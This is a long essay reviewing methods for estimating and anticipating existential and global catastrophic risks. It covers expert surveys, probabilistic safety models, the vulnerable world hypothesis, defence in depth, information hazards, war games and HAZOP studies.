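No method did well on everything, and the more rigorous ones were generally harder to use. Bayesian networks scored among the best, yet Beard and colleagues found that nobody had applied one directly to existential risk. About 45% of the sources, including every source on artificial intelligence, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Mechanism-based work can tie probabilities to data, but much of the existing literature does so only partly or not at all.

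Even researchers who use the same model can disagree. Two groups estimated the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza by multiplying the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity would fail to contain it. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. The shared model can still help them find the source of the disagreement, but a minister who received only one answer would not know how much it depended on the choice of inputs.

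Past data can mislead too, because rare events often don't appear in a short record. Beard and colleagues give the example of asteroids of a certain size, which strike the Earth with probability 0.004 per year. About two in three centuries would contain no strike, and an analyst who looked only at strikes would then underestimate the danger. Records of near misses help correct this, but they help less with catastrophes that would have killed the observers, since nobody would have survived to record one.

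Beard and colleagues nevertheless thought that the field needed numbers. In their view, mapping many possible futures is not enough when people have to set priorities or decide whether a technology that reduces one risk is worth the increase in another. They recommended much wider use of structured methods for questioning experts, and one of their examples shows how scenarios can help in them. When the researcher David Manheim asked specialists in infectious disease about a natural outbreak that would kill a billion people, they disputed that it could happen. He then asked them to work out what properties such a disease would need. Most reached reasonable agreement, and the one who still called it impossible now gave the reason that public health measures would always be enough to stop it.

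Baum (2020) replied to the review in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, arguing that an estimate must take severity into account because the probability of a catastrophe depends on how bad an event has to be to count as one. He also thought that better analysis would need large investments, and that researchers should design it to support decisions. Both points matter in the laboratory example, where the answer would change if the threshold were a hundredth of humanity, and a full network might cost more than better monitoring.

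### Screening 302 known hazards

In a 2023 study published by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, Stauffer and colleagues tried to find out which known hazards deserve this effort. They started with a catalogue of 302 hazards, including floods, pesticides and cyberattacks, that the office had compiled with the International Science Council. They surveyed experts in each type of hazard, asking which ones could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe and how. They used 254 responses, excluded any hazard with fewer than five responses, and ranked the rest by how much respondents agreed. They also reviewed the literature and consulted experts before and after the survey.

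The ten hazards with the most agreement were:

- volcanic gases and aerosols
- deadly pandemics, antimicrobial resistance and harmful algal blooms
- nuclear weapons and nuclear winter, radiation, infrastructure disruption, and failures or attacks involving internet-connected devices
- international armed conflict, and environmental damage from conflict

Stauffer and colleagues argued for focusing on this small minority of hazards. They also thought that preparing for the features these hazards share, such as rapid growth and the ability to overwhelm emergency services, would help against new hazards that nobody can predict.

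However, agreement among experts is a weak measure of danger. All 26 people who gave an opinion on armed conflict thought it could escalate, but 38 of 77 said the same of flash floods. It is hard to see how a flash flood could kill a tenth of humanity, so many respondents may have used a much lower threshold. The final ten also included harmful algal blooms but not asteroids, which were in the catalogue. The survey helps narrow a long list, but it does not establish how likely or severe any of the ten would be.

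The catalogue had large gaps. Respondents pointed out that it omitted climate change and artificial intelligence, and Stauffer and colleagues added both to their discussion as processes that could create or worsen many other hazards. The screening therefore corrected its starting list to some extent. But researchers had studied both dangers for years, and such a survey was much less likely to reveal a danger that none of the respondents had heard of.

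### The dispute over possibilistic thinking

Supporters of starting from known mechanisms also worry that searching for unheard-of dangers could do harm. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, Brookings Institution, 2020) examines officials who use fictional scenarios to plan for war and new technology. Much of this planning relies on possibilistic thinking, reasoning from what could happen and how bad it would be without first asking how likely it is.

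Their main objection is that, without probabilities, planners have little basis for choosing among endless possible futures and may pick the most exotic or frightening one. They cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of the nuclear-war scenarios at RAND, a research organisation that advised the American military, assumed a surprise attack on the United States in 1960, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for it meant keeping weapons ready to launch at short notice, which made accidental war more likely. They also criticise the "one percent doctrine", under which American officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty, and connect it with the alarm over Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

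Montgomery and Nelson take the term from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who defended possibilistic thinking in *Worst Cases* (2006). By their account, he thinks it suits events whose probability is unknown, or so low that people disregard it. Before the attacks of September 2001, American agencies had received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons. According to a finding that Clarke quotes, they failed to act because they "found the plot highly unlikely". Judging the attack improbable gave them a reason to stop thinking about what it would do.

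In a later article Clarke discussed Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise that simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. It showed that hospitals had no spare capacity for a surge of patients and that state and federal authorities would clash. Nobody had to know the probability of an attack to learn this. Clarke also wanted such stories to change as little of the known world as possible and to let people do only what real people could do.

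Clarke's cases show that scenarios can teach planners something even without probabilities, but they involve dangers that someone had already described. Doctors knew smallpox well, and the agencies already had warnings about aircraft, so neither case shows that planners can find an unanticipated failure. The cases also give little help in deciding which scenarios deserve an exercise, since a smallpox attack seems a sensible choice largely because people know how smallpox spreads.

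The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Montgomery and Nelson accept that probabilistic thinking leads people to round small risks down to zero and concentrate on known problems. They recommend that officials commission varied scenarios, including ordinary ones, and have experts base the events on established theory. They also adapt Clarke's rule about changing as little as possible, and warn against stories that depend on major disruptions in technology. That advice would exclude many foolish scenarios, but in 1930 it would also have excluded the atomic bomb.

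### Causes that are missing from the model

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has encouraged the use of probabilistic models in all its work since 1995, so it has had to decide how to handle the causes they omit. Its current guidance, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), separates three kinds of uncertainty about a model. Parameter uncertainty concerns the model's numbers, such as how often a pump fails. Model uncertainty concerns how it represents events, such as operators' response to an alarm. Completeness uncertainty concerns what it leaves out. In an earlier draft, the NRC mentioned two sources of completeness uncertainty: phenomena that nobody has recognised, and known factors that there is no agreed method for including.

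Analysts can screen an omission if they can name it. If a reactor model leaves out tornadoes, for example, they can do a bounding analysis, which uses a deliberately pessimistic assumption, such as that every severe tornado at the site damages the reactor core. If even this adds very little to the total risk, they can safely leave tornadoes out. They cannot do this calculation for a phenomenon nobody has recognised, so Drouin and colleagues include monitoring, feedback and corrective action among the ways to deal with completeness uncertainty. A leaking valve may alert an operator to an overlooked fault years before the fault could cause a meltdown. Some threats to civilisation may give similar early signs, but others may not, and after an extinction nobody would remain to correct the model.

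The Space Shuttle shows how large the omissions can be. According to Everett and Dezfuli, the Shuttle's early risk model captured only a small fraction of the risk NASA later recognised. They say such gaps typically come from organisational problems and unplanned interactions between parts. In 1986 hot gas leaked past a seal on *Challenger* and struck the fuel tank, which ruptured. In 2003 foam from *Columbia*'s tank punctured the edge of the wing, and hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry.

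Rocket engineers can estimate how much risk their analysis misses. Everett and Dezfuli measure the completeness of an analysis as the probability of failure from known causes divided by the probability of failure from any cause. Even the most reliable launch vehicles have failed about once in 200 launches. If a model of a new rocket gives one failure in 1,000, but engineers expect one in 200 from experience with similar rockets, the model probably captures only a fifth of the risk. They can add a branch for unknown causes to make up the difference. Analysts of existential risk cannot calculate the fraction in this way because they have no comparable civilisations whose failures they could count.

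### When the argument itself is wrong

A model may also be wrong about a hazard that it does contain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this means for very low estimates. Let *X* mean that the catastrophe occurs, and let *A* mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so the catastrophe must happen in one of those two cases:

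*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X* and *A*) + *P*(*X* and not *A*).

The probability that two things are both true equals the probability of one of them multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. Applying this rule to both terms gives

*P*(*X*) = *P*(*X*|*A*)*P*(*A*) + *P*(*X*|not *A*)*P*(not *A*).

A safety report supplies only *P*(*X*|*A*), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that it gives one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that the catastrophe would have a probability of one in a thousand if it were. Then

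*P*(*X*) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the report's calculation more precise would change the total by almost nothing.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many serious errors never lead to a retraction. Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew that radioactivity produces heat. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of at most 8 megatons and got 15, because their model neglected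 the contribution of one form of lithium. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases.

The main test case is the safety assessment of particle colliders. Some people feared that a collider at Brookhaven in the United States might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about thirty steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed. Part of the case for safety was that natural cosmic rays had not destroyed the Earth. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival proved less than it seemed.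 They corrected for this flaw and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year, so the correction did not reveal a greater danger.

The weakest number in the formula is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues concede that people have very little idea what it should be. If it were one in a million in the example above, the total probability of catastrophe would be only about two in a billion. Someone who doubts the report must therefore give a reason, which the formula does not provide, to expect danger when the argument fails.

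A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than the estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. The difference is even greater for the figure that a physicist gave in a talk on collider safety, which *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports as less than 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord and colleagues argue that the formula would not forbid every activity. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world, but they answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it is just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

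Modellers can reduce the problem by finding independent arguments for the same conclusion. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other figures unchanged, the total falls from one in a million to about two in a billion. A later safety study of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva used this strategy to address the fear that the collider might create a dangerous black hole. It argued that such a hole would evaporate, that a stable one would be unlikely to lose its electric charge in the way the disaster required, and that dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The gain is smaller when the arguments share a theory, because one mistake in that theory could defeat them all.

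The correction matters only when an estimate is very low. It might change a risk of 10% to 10.001%, so it gives little reason to distrust models of nuclear war or pandemics that already show a substantial danger. It matters most for hazards that experts have dismissed. Mirror bacteria were once dismissed, for example, with an argument that failed on the point that made them dangerous. People who search for unanticipated failures could therefore start with the most confident dismissals and ask what would happen if the reasons for them were wrong.

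## The case for general warnings and all-purpose resilience

People who write new scenarios and people who model known hazards both hope to identify a danger before it strikes. A third group thinks we will often fail to do this, and that it isn't always necessary.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known general warning, from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that do moderate harm or mix harm with good. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has drawn many balls and no black one so far, which Bostrom puts down to luck. Nobody can put a ball back, because people cannot un-invent things.

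Nuclear weapons could have been a black ball. A bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines that physics were different and anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Very few people would want to destroy a city, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity, but a population of billions would still include hundreds of them. When Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933, nobody knew that the bomb would be hard to build.

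According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it moves far enough away from the "semi-anarchic default condition". This is Bostrom's name for a world with three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to reliably stop an individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
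- No reliable mechanism solves global coordination problems, especially where countries' vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act out of self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is closer to a global catastrophe than to an existential one. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

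Besides a weapon that anyone can build, a black ball could be a technology that gives states a strong reason to attack first. Missile submarines helped to stabilise the Cold War because neither side could expect to sink the other's fleet in a surprise attack, and an easy way to track the submarines would have removed that assurance. A technology could also give billions of people an incentive to take small actions that are ruinous in combination, as burning fossil fuels would be if the climate were several times more sensitive than it is. Or it could carry a hidden risk of accident, like the feared production of strange matter in a collider.

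Bostrom looks for policies that would work without anyone knowing which black ball is coming. He rejects a general halt to technology because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, but this mostly buys time. He doubts that changing people's motives would achieve much. Suppose that 10,000 people would destroy civilisation if they could, and that the number needed to succeed could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold step equally likely. Halving the group would prevent the disaster only if success took more than 5,000 people. That range covers about 0.3 of the four tenfold steps, a probability of about 7.5%.

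This leaves much stronger policing and global governance. In Bostrom's most extreme illustration of such policing, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers decide whether to intervene. He calculates that this system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. It might catch a lone bomb-maker, but it would not stop a government with good reason to strike first, so he thinks a general solution needs stronger global governance as well.

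Bostrom says almost nothing in the paper about the dangers of these measures because he considers them already well known. These dangers matter a great deal, since a world government with total surveillance could become the kind of stable, miserable order that he counts as an existential disaster. A general warning does little to help readers weigh that risk against the one it describes, because it gives no probability for either.

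### What the critics of the urn propose

Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects that the urn makes invention look random. Engineers develop new technologies from existing ones in steps they can explain, so he thinks researchers could map the possibilities in advance, much as strategy games lay out inventions in a "tech tree". They could then find the black balls and leave them in the urn. He presents this as an addition to Bostrom's policies, but it would replace the general warning with a set of specific ones. Mapping is also least likely to work for the technologies that matter most here, those nobody has predicted, because their links to present knowledge may be too weak to map. Ćirković replies that people have often been wrong to call a technical task impossible, but admits that this does not show the task is possible.

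He also warns that surveillance could increase the number of people who want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. His evidence is mostly the novel and general scholarship on totalitarianism, so the size of the effect is unknown. By the arithmetic above, even doubling the number of such people might raise the risk only modestly.

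The hypothesis also can't be tested in the usual way. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that it concerns all possible future technologies, and that the harm from any one of them depends on what surrounds it. Fire, for example, is less dangerous in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant buildings. Even a cheap doomsday machine would show only that such a thing can exist, not that disaster was nearly inevitable. Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its own destruction near-inevitable. He thinks many technology enthusiasts assume this without arguing for it.

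Nielsen takes the warning seriously partly because of a planet he imagined. Its atmosphere is carbon dioxide, which normally puts out fires, and its sand is magnesium with a thin inert coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire. Once they learn enough chemistry to make oxygen and an intense spark, one of them could ignite the sand and burn everything on the surface. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations, but the example shows how a civilisation could have a simple way to destroy itself and no reason to suspect it. It also shows how much general warnings rely on scenarios, since both Nielsen and Bostrom had to invent a concrete sequence of events to make the broad claim believable.

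### Collapse without a black ball

Civilisation might also fail without inventing anything especially dangerous. Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that harmless and even beneficial technologies can accumulate until a shock brings down the systems that depend on them. A traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and some draught animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and remote servers, and a failure in any of these could affect thousands of farms at once.

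He begins with a simple model. If a system needs all *n* of its parts, and part *i* fails independently with probability *F*ᵢ, then the system fails with probability

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ).

With fifty parts that each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, this comes to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Real systems have spare parts and substitutes, which lower the figure, but they also have hidden connections. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from the same factory, which had shut down.

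Companies have some reason to prevent such failures, but Manheim expects them to spend too little. A company that goes bankrupt loses only its own value, even if its collapse harms everyone who depended on it. Moderate spending on safety could make matters worse in the long run, because rarer failures give people time to build larger and more tightly connected systems.

Manheim states the assumptions his hypothesis depends on. One is that fragility will remain hard to find. If engineers could easily anticipate failures, they could replace expensive general resilience with cheaper backups for specific faults. General resilience is therefore worth its extra cost only while searching works badly. Whether fragility will remain hard to find is one of the main disagreements between the third group and its opponents.

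The path from fragility to a global collapse is less certain. It requires that people cannot return to simpler methods, that complexity grows faster than failures reveal it, and that failures spread or happen at the same time. Manheim finds each condition plausible and offers some evidence for it, though he acknowledges that engineers have made computer networks resilient by design. Unlike the dangers in Bostrom's other cases, this one would not shrink if governments watched everyone or if nobody wished any harm. Manheim recommends investing more in technologies that promote resilience and paying closer attention to what would happen if a new technology failed.

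### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave the general argument for this kind of preparation in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they appear and learning to bounce back. Anticipation suits dangers that people can predict and prevent. Where they can do neither, Wildavsky thought, a society that tries to guard against every imagined danger will spend most of its money on things that never happen. It would do better to build up wealth, knowledge and skill, which people can use against whatever problem arises.

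He also objected to demands that a new technology be proved safe before anyone uses it. People discover many dangers, and many remedies, only by trying things on a small scale and correcting their mistakes. Requiring a guarantee against error before every trial would stop much of this learning and leave society less able to handle the next surprise.

This works well for dangers that arrive in small doses. Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, because nobody learns from the first error. Wildavsky's argument is therefore strongest for disasters that start small and grow, where a quick recovery may prevent something worse, and weakest for cases like Nielsen's imaginary planet, where the first fire leaves no chance to recover.

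### From hazards to vulnerabilities and exposures

A society can also reduce its risk by changing what a disaster would find when it arrived. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, borrow a formula from the study of natural disasters:

existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure.

A hazard is an external source of danger, such as an earthquake. Vulnerability is a weakness in the society, such as buildings that collapse when the ground shakes, and exposure is where the two meet, as when those buildings stand in an earthquake zone. Liu and his co-authors think researchers have concentrated too much on hazards that could kill everyone directly. A vulnerable and exposed society could also collapse after an ordinary shock or many small ones, and historians have found that earlier civilisations sometimes did.

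One way to classify vulnerabilities is by how people come to have them. Some are part of being human, such as the need for food and air. Others come from failing to act, like the lack of a working defence against asteroids, or from acting carelessly, like the worldwide reliance on a few staple crops. Governments also maintain some on purpose. For example, a state that keeps missiles ready to launch on warning accepts a higher risk of accidental war to deter its enemies. Law and policy can do little about basic human needs, but they can reduce the other kinds of vulnerability.

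The formula is best read as a checklist, because nobody has defined units for multiplying its three terms. It still explains how planners could reduce risk without identifying the next hazard. A country that grew a wider range of crops would be safer from a new plant disease, whether the disease evolved naturally or came from a laboratory.

Liu and colleagues recognise two limits. Some hazards, such as a physics experiment that made the Earth uninhabitable, would be so large that no change in society would matter. Remedies can also create new dangers. Better automated surveillance might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it would also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, and it might reveal the location of missiles that deter a nuclear attack only while they stay hidden.

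### Defence in depth

If nobody knows which catastrophe is coming, it makes sense to have more than one chance to stop it. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of protection, all of which must fail for humanity to go extinct. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone. Some people add to resilience without trying to, by living in remote places or having several years' worth of stored food.

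Suppose that over a century prevention fails with probability 0.2. If it does, response fails with probability 0.1, and if both fail, resilience fails with probability 0.05. These figures are invented. The probability of extinction is then

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Halving any one of the three figures would halve the total, as the forum page *Defense in depth* points out, even though halving the first means removing ten percentage points and halving the last only two and a half. If early improvements to each layer are cheap and later ones are expensive, a sensible planner will spend something on all three. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reach the same conclusion and say that it usually holds.

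The second and third figures must describe what happens after the earlier layers have already failed. Averages taken over all circumstances can mislead, because the same conditions may weaken every layer. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be cooperative or divided during the century:

| | Cooperative | Divided | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention fails | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Response fails | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
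| Resilience fails | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| All three fail | 0.0001 | 0.0036 | 0.00185 |

The average for each layer matches the figure used before, but the true risk is almost twice as high, and nearly all of it comes from the divided world. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend work on risk factors such as bad global governance, which might never kill everyone directly but can weaken all the defences at once.

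In their scheme, an "unseen risk" is a danger that a small group creates without knowing it, for example with a new technology, and a "latent risk" is one that large numbers of people create unknowingly. Asbestos was a latent risk, though it never threatened human survival. The invented packaging compound that makes a generation infertile is another. Prevention often fails against such dangers because nobody knows there is anything to prevent. The resilience layer is valuable against unanticipated failures mainly because it needs less foresight. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still recommend regular searches for unknown risks, because people can try to prevent a danger once somebody has identified it.

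### When naming a danger makes it worse

Searching for new ways civilisation could fail carries a risk that storing food does not, because finding one may help someone to cause it. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A detailed scenario is more likely to create such a hazard than a general warning, because the details that make it useful to a regulator, such as a definite sequence of steps, can also make it useful to an attacker.

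Biologists have argued for years over whether to publish the details of dangerous research. By 2011 two research teams had made a strain of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a rough guide to how influenza spreads among people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. Critics replied that health officials needed those details to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild, and that no system existed for sharing them only with people who should have them. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its advice, voting unanimously to support publishing one and 12 to 6 to support publishing the other. Both appeared in full that year.

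The disagreement was partly about who would use the information first. Publication is safer if defenders can act on the information quickly, and otherwise secrecy is safer. Software companies often ask researchers to report a flaw privately so that the company can fix it before the public hears. Biology rarely allows such a quick fix, because a vaccine may take months or years to develop and distribute.

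However, secrecy also keeps a danger from people who could prevent it. Bostrom illustrates the problem with Szilard, who wanted other physicists to stop publishing on chain reactions. Few would listen unless he explained why, but explaining would spread the idea further. Even a government ban would lead physicists to speculate about the reason, and some would work it out. Bostrom concludes that censorship is at best a stopgap. The scientists who warned about mirror life explained their reasoning in public, and it is hard to see how they could otherwise have persuaded funders to give up the research. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also note that people often hide dangers they have created because they fear blame, and that this can make an accident more likely or more severe.

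General warnings can be hazardous too. In a 1999 memo that a journalist later found on an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had become interested in biological and chemical weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. The group had learned from these remarks only that the subject was worth pursuing, not how to make the weapons. Nielsen thinks early warnings about artificial intelligence similarly inspired several power-seeking people to found what became leading AI companies.

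The argument from information hazards therefore supports caution about what analysts publish more than abandoning the search. It applies mainly to dangers that somebody might cause on purpose. Nobody can use a description of a super-volcano to set one off, and a manufacturer that learns its coating causes infertility has good reason to withdraw it. For deliberate attacks, a small group could examine scenarios in private and publish only the precautions it recommends, though outsiders would then find it hard to judge whether those were sensible.

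### No buffer works against every cause

Even all-purpose resilience measures don't protect against every disaster. A large store of grain would help people survive a volcanic winter, when harvests might fail for several years, but it wouldn't help against the packaging compound, which leaves people well fed and unable to have children. A bank of frozen eggs and sperm, collected before the compound went on sale, might give people more time to respond, though it would be no use in a famine. Few people would think of building such a bank on a global scale unless they had first imagined this kind of disaster.

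Even the grain store depends on assumptions about what will go wrong. A planner has to decide how many years the grain should last, and a supply that outlasts the cooling from an eruption might run out during a longer nuclear winter. Grain kept near major ports would be easy to distribute after an eruption but might burn in a nuclear war. In a severe pandemic there might be plenty of food but too few healthy people to deliver it. Someone who claims to prepare for anything has usually chosen a set of scenarios without writing them down, so others cannot criticise the choice.

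Supporters of resilience can reasonably reply that planners need to foresee only the effects of a disaster, not its cause. Eruptions, asteroid impacts and nuclear wars can all block sunlight and ruin harvests. If governments in 1930 had stored several years of food in case of a great eruption, the food would also have given some protection against nuclear winter, half a century before Crutzen and Birks drew attention to the smoke from nuclear war. Disasters probably have far fewer kinds of effect than causes, so a list of effects should be easier to complete.

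Such a list can still have gaps. Physical reserves give little protection from a permanent loss of human influence, in which everyone might remain alive and well fed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues deliberately limit their three layers to extinction. Searching for scenarios can help fill these gaps even when the imagined cause is wrong. The packaging compound does not exist, but imagining it shows that food stores and refuges offer no protection against worldwide infertility, whatever the cause.

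## Methods for generating unanticipated failures, and what they have produced

Finding a gap like that one means thinking of a disaster that planners have not considered, and it isn't obvious how to do this on purpose. Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, called this difficulty an "impossibility theorem". He wrote in a 1987 essay on war games that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him".

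The theorem is true by definition, because anything on such a list has occurred to whoever wrote it. But a hint or a better question may lead someone to an idea they haven't had yet, and an idea that would never occur to one person may be obvious to another.

Schelling thought that games work for this second reason, because an opponent can make the move that a player left out. He compared this to a drawing with a hidden face. The person who drew the face can't help seeing it, so they can learn how hard it is to find only by showing the drawing to somebody else. He also insisted that a proper game has at least two groups making decisions, with neither knowing the other's plans or having all of its information. The groups then misread each other, much as governments do, and this can produce a crisis that neither would have written down alone.

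Even a group cannot list what would never occur to any of its members, so it helps to ask where the new ideas are supposed to come from in each method of generating scenarios.

### Adversarial games

In a typical political game, the organisers write an opening situation, such as a blockade, and put two or more teams in separate rooms. Each team sends its move to a control group, which works out the results and tells each team only what it could plausibly know. After several rounds, the teams meet and compare what they intended with what their opponents thought they intended.

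RAND analysts developed many of these games, and their best-known results come from the early 1960s. In a brochure on its gaming work, RAND traces the idea of a hotline between the American president and the Soviet leader to a 1961 game. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes a 1962 American game on Vietnam. The team playing the communist side said afterwards that it had aimed to win even if that took years, while the American side seemed to want only to avoid losing. The organisers concluded that American troops sent into such a war "will be there for some time". The game took place two years before the Gulf of Tonkin incident, which led to a much larger American war. Later games with different players and situations had similar results.

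Both results are useful, and interaction with an opponent seems to have produced them. However, neither was an unanticipated failure. France had already lost a long war in Vietnam in 1954, and people had worried for years that nuclear powers might misunderstand each other. Organisations that run games are more likely to remember the successful ones, so to measure how often games reveal real dangers, researchers would also have to count the warnings that came to nothing.

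The design of a game affects what players find. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) examines two versions of RAND's "Cold War Games" from the 1950s, one designed by RAND's mathematicians and the other by its social scientists. Players in the mathematicians' game were quick to launch nuclear weapons, while those in the social scientists' game held back. The article attributes the difference mainly to the greater realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions. Such opposite results would be a problem for someone who wanted a forecast, but an analyst collecting possible failures could record both. The analyst should still ask which other outcomes the designs had made unlikely.

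RAND staff disagreed about how far to trust the games' results. In 1964 Robert Levine, Schelling and William Jones debated the question in a series of internal papers. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine found the issues still relevant 27 years later and published the whole exchange. He had objected that games rely on "ersatz history" and "ersatz people". An American who plays a Soviet leader, for example, has an American's ideas about Soviet leaders, so the opposing team may not produce a truly foreign move. Jones replied that designers could start with today's newspapers and add only tomorrow's equipment. That makes a game more believable, but it also keeps players close to conflicts that journalists already cover. A decade after the exchange, Brewer (1974), in *Gaming*, still listed validation methods among the topics that needed research.

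Games also need players with aims. They suit wars, and they could suit the gradual loss of human influence, with teams playing companies, governments and voters whose sensible decisions together cause a disaster. They are much less suited to the invented packaging compound, because players can't learn what a molecule does to a foetus from a game if nobody involved knows.

### Guide words for every part of a system

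Chemical engineers have a method that relies less on inspiration. A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which engineers at the British company ICI developed in the 1960s, works through a plant one part at a time:

1. Divide the plant into parts, and state what each is meant to do. For example, a pipe should carry ten litres of coolant a second to a reactor.
2. Combine that purpose with each word on a fixed list. The usual guide words are *no*, *more*, *less*, *as well as*, *part of*, *reverse* and *other than*.
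3. Turn each combination into a deviation, such as no coolant, too much coolant or coolant flowing backwards.
4. Ask what could cause the deviation, what would follow, and which safeguards exist.
5. Record the answers and assign any further work to a named person.

A rule generates questions such as what happens if coolant flows backwards, so the team doesn't have to think of them unprompted, though it still has to answer them. A society has no engineering drawings, but analysts can try the same procedure on a simplified description of the society.

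Take an invented country that gets all its drinking water from deep wells. Its supply has six parts: water, electricity, pumps, spare parts, repairs and training. Technicians repair the pumps when they break, and young technicians learn by helping older ones. Applying some of the guide words to repairs gives the following:

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No pump needs repair for many years | Technicians lose practice, and young ones never learn |
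| More | Many pumps need repair in the same year | Technicians cannot keep up, and some towns run dry |
| Part of | Technicians replace a broken pump but no longer open it up | The country depends on a foreign factory |
| Reverse | A repair leaves the pump in a worse state | Breakdowns rise, and managers blame the manufacturer |

In the first row, the word "no" makes planners consider a pump that never breaks, which most would otherwise regard as good news and leave off a list of hazards.

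The procedure has two gaps. If nobody had listed training as a part of the water supply, the team would not have applied any guide words to it. Teams also usually consider one deviation at a time. Six parts and seven guide words give 42 prompts, which a team could discuss in a few days. But there are 861 pairs of prompts and 11,480 sets of three, so a team can't examine every combination. This matters for civilisation because disasters it could survive separately may be fatal together.

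Safety engineers can measure what a HAZOP missed by checking, after each accident, whether its worksheets listed the cause. The share of accidents listed can understate how many dangers the review found, because engineers prevent many of the accidents it lists. Suppose that a plant can fail in 100 equally likely ways, that the review lists 90 of them, and that engineers fix 80 of those 90. The review listed ten of the 20 that remain, so investigators would find the causes of about half of later accidents in the worksheets, even though the review had listed 90% of the original dangers.

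Vague entries cause the opposite error. An entry that reads only "leak" will match almost any accident at a chemical plant, so a fair comparison should require the cause and the main steps to match. We would learn little about civilisation even from a high score under that rule, because a plant is easier to analyse. Engineers know what pipes it contains. Analysts can miss most of the danger even in a machine that people designed, as they did in the Space Shuttle's early risk model.

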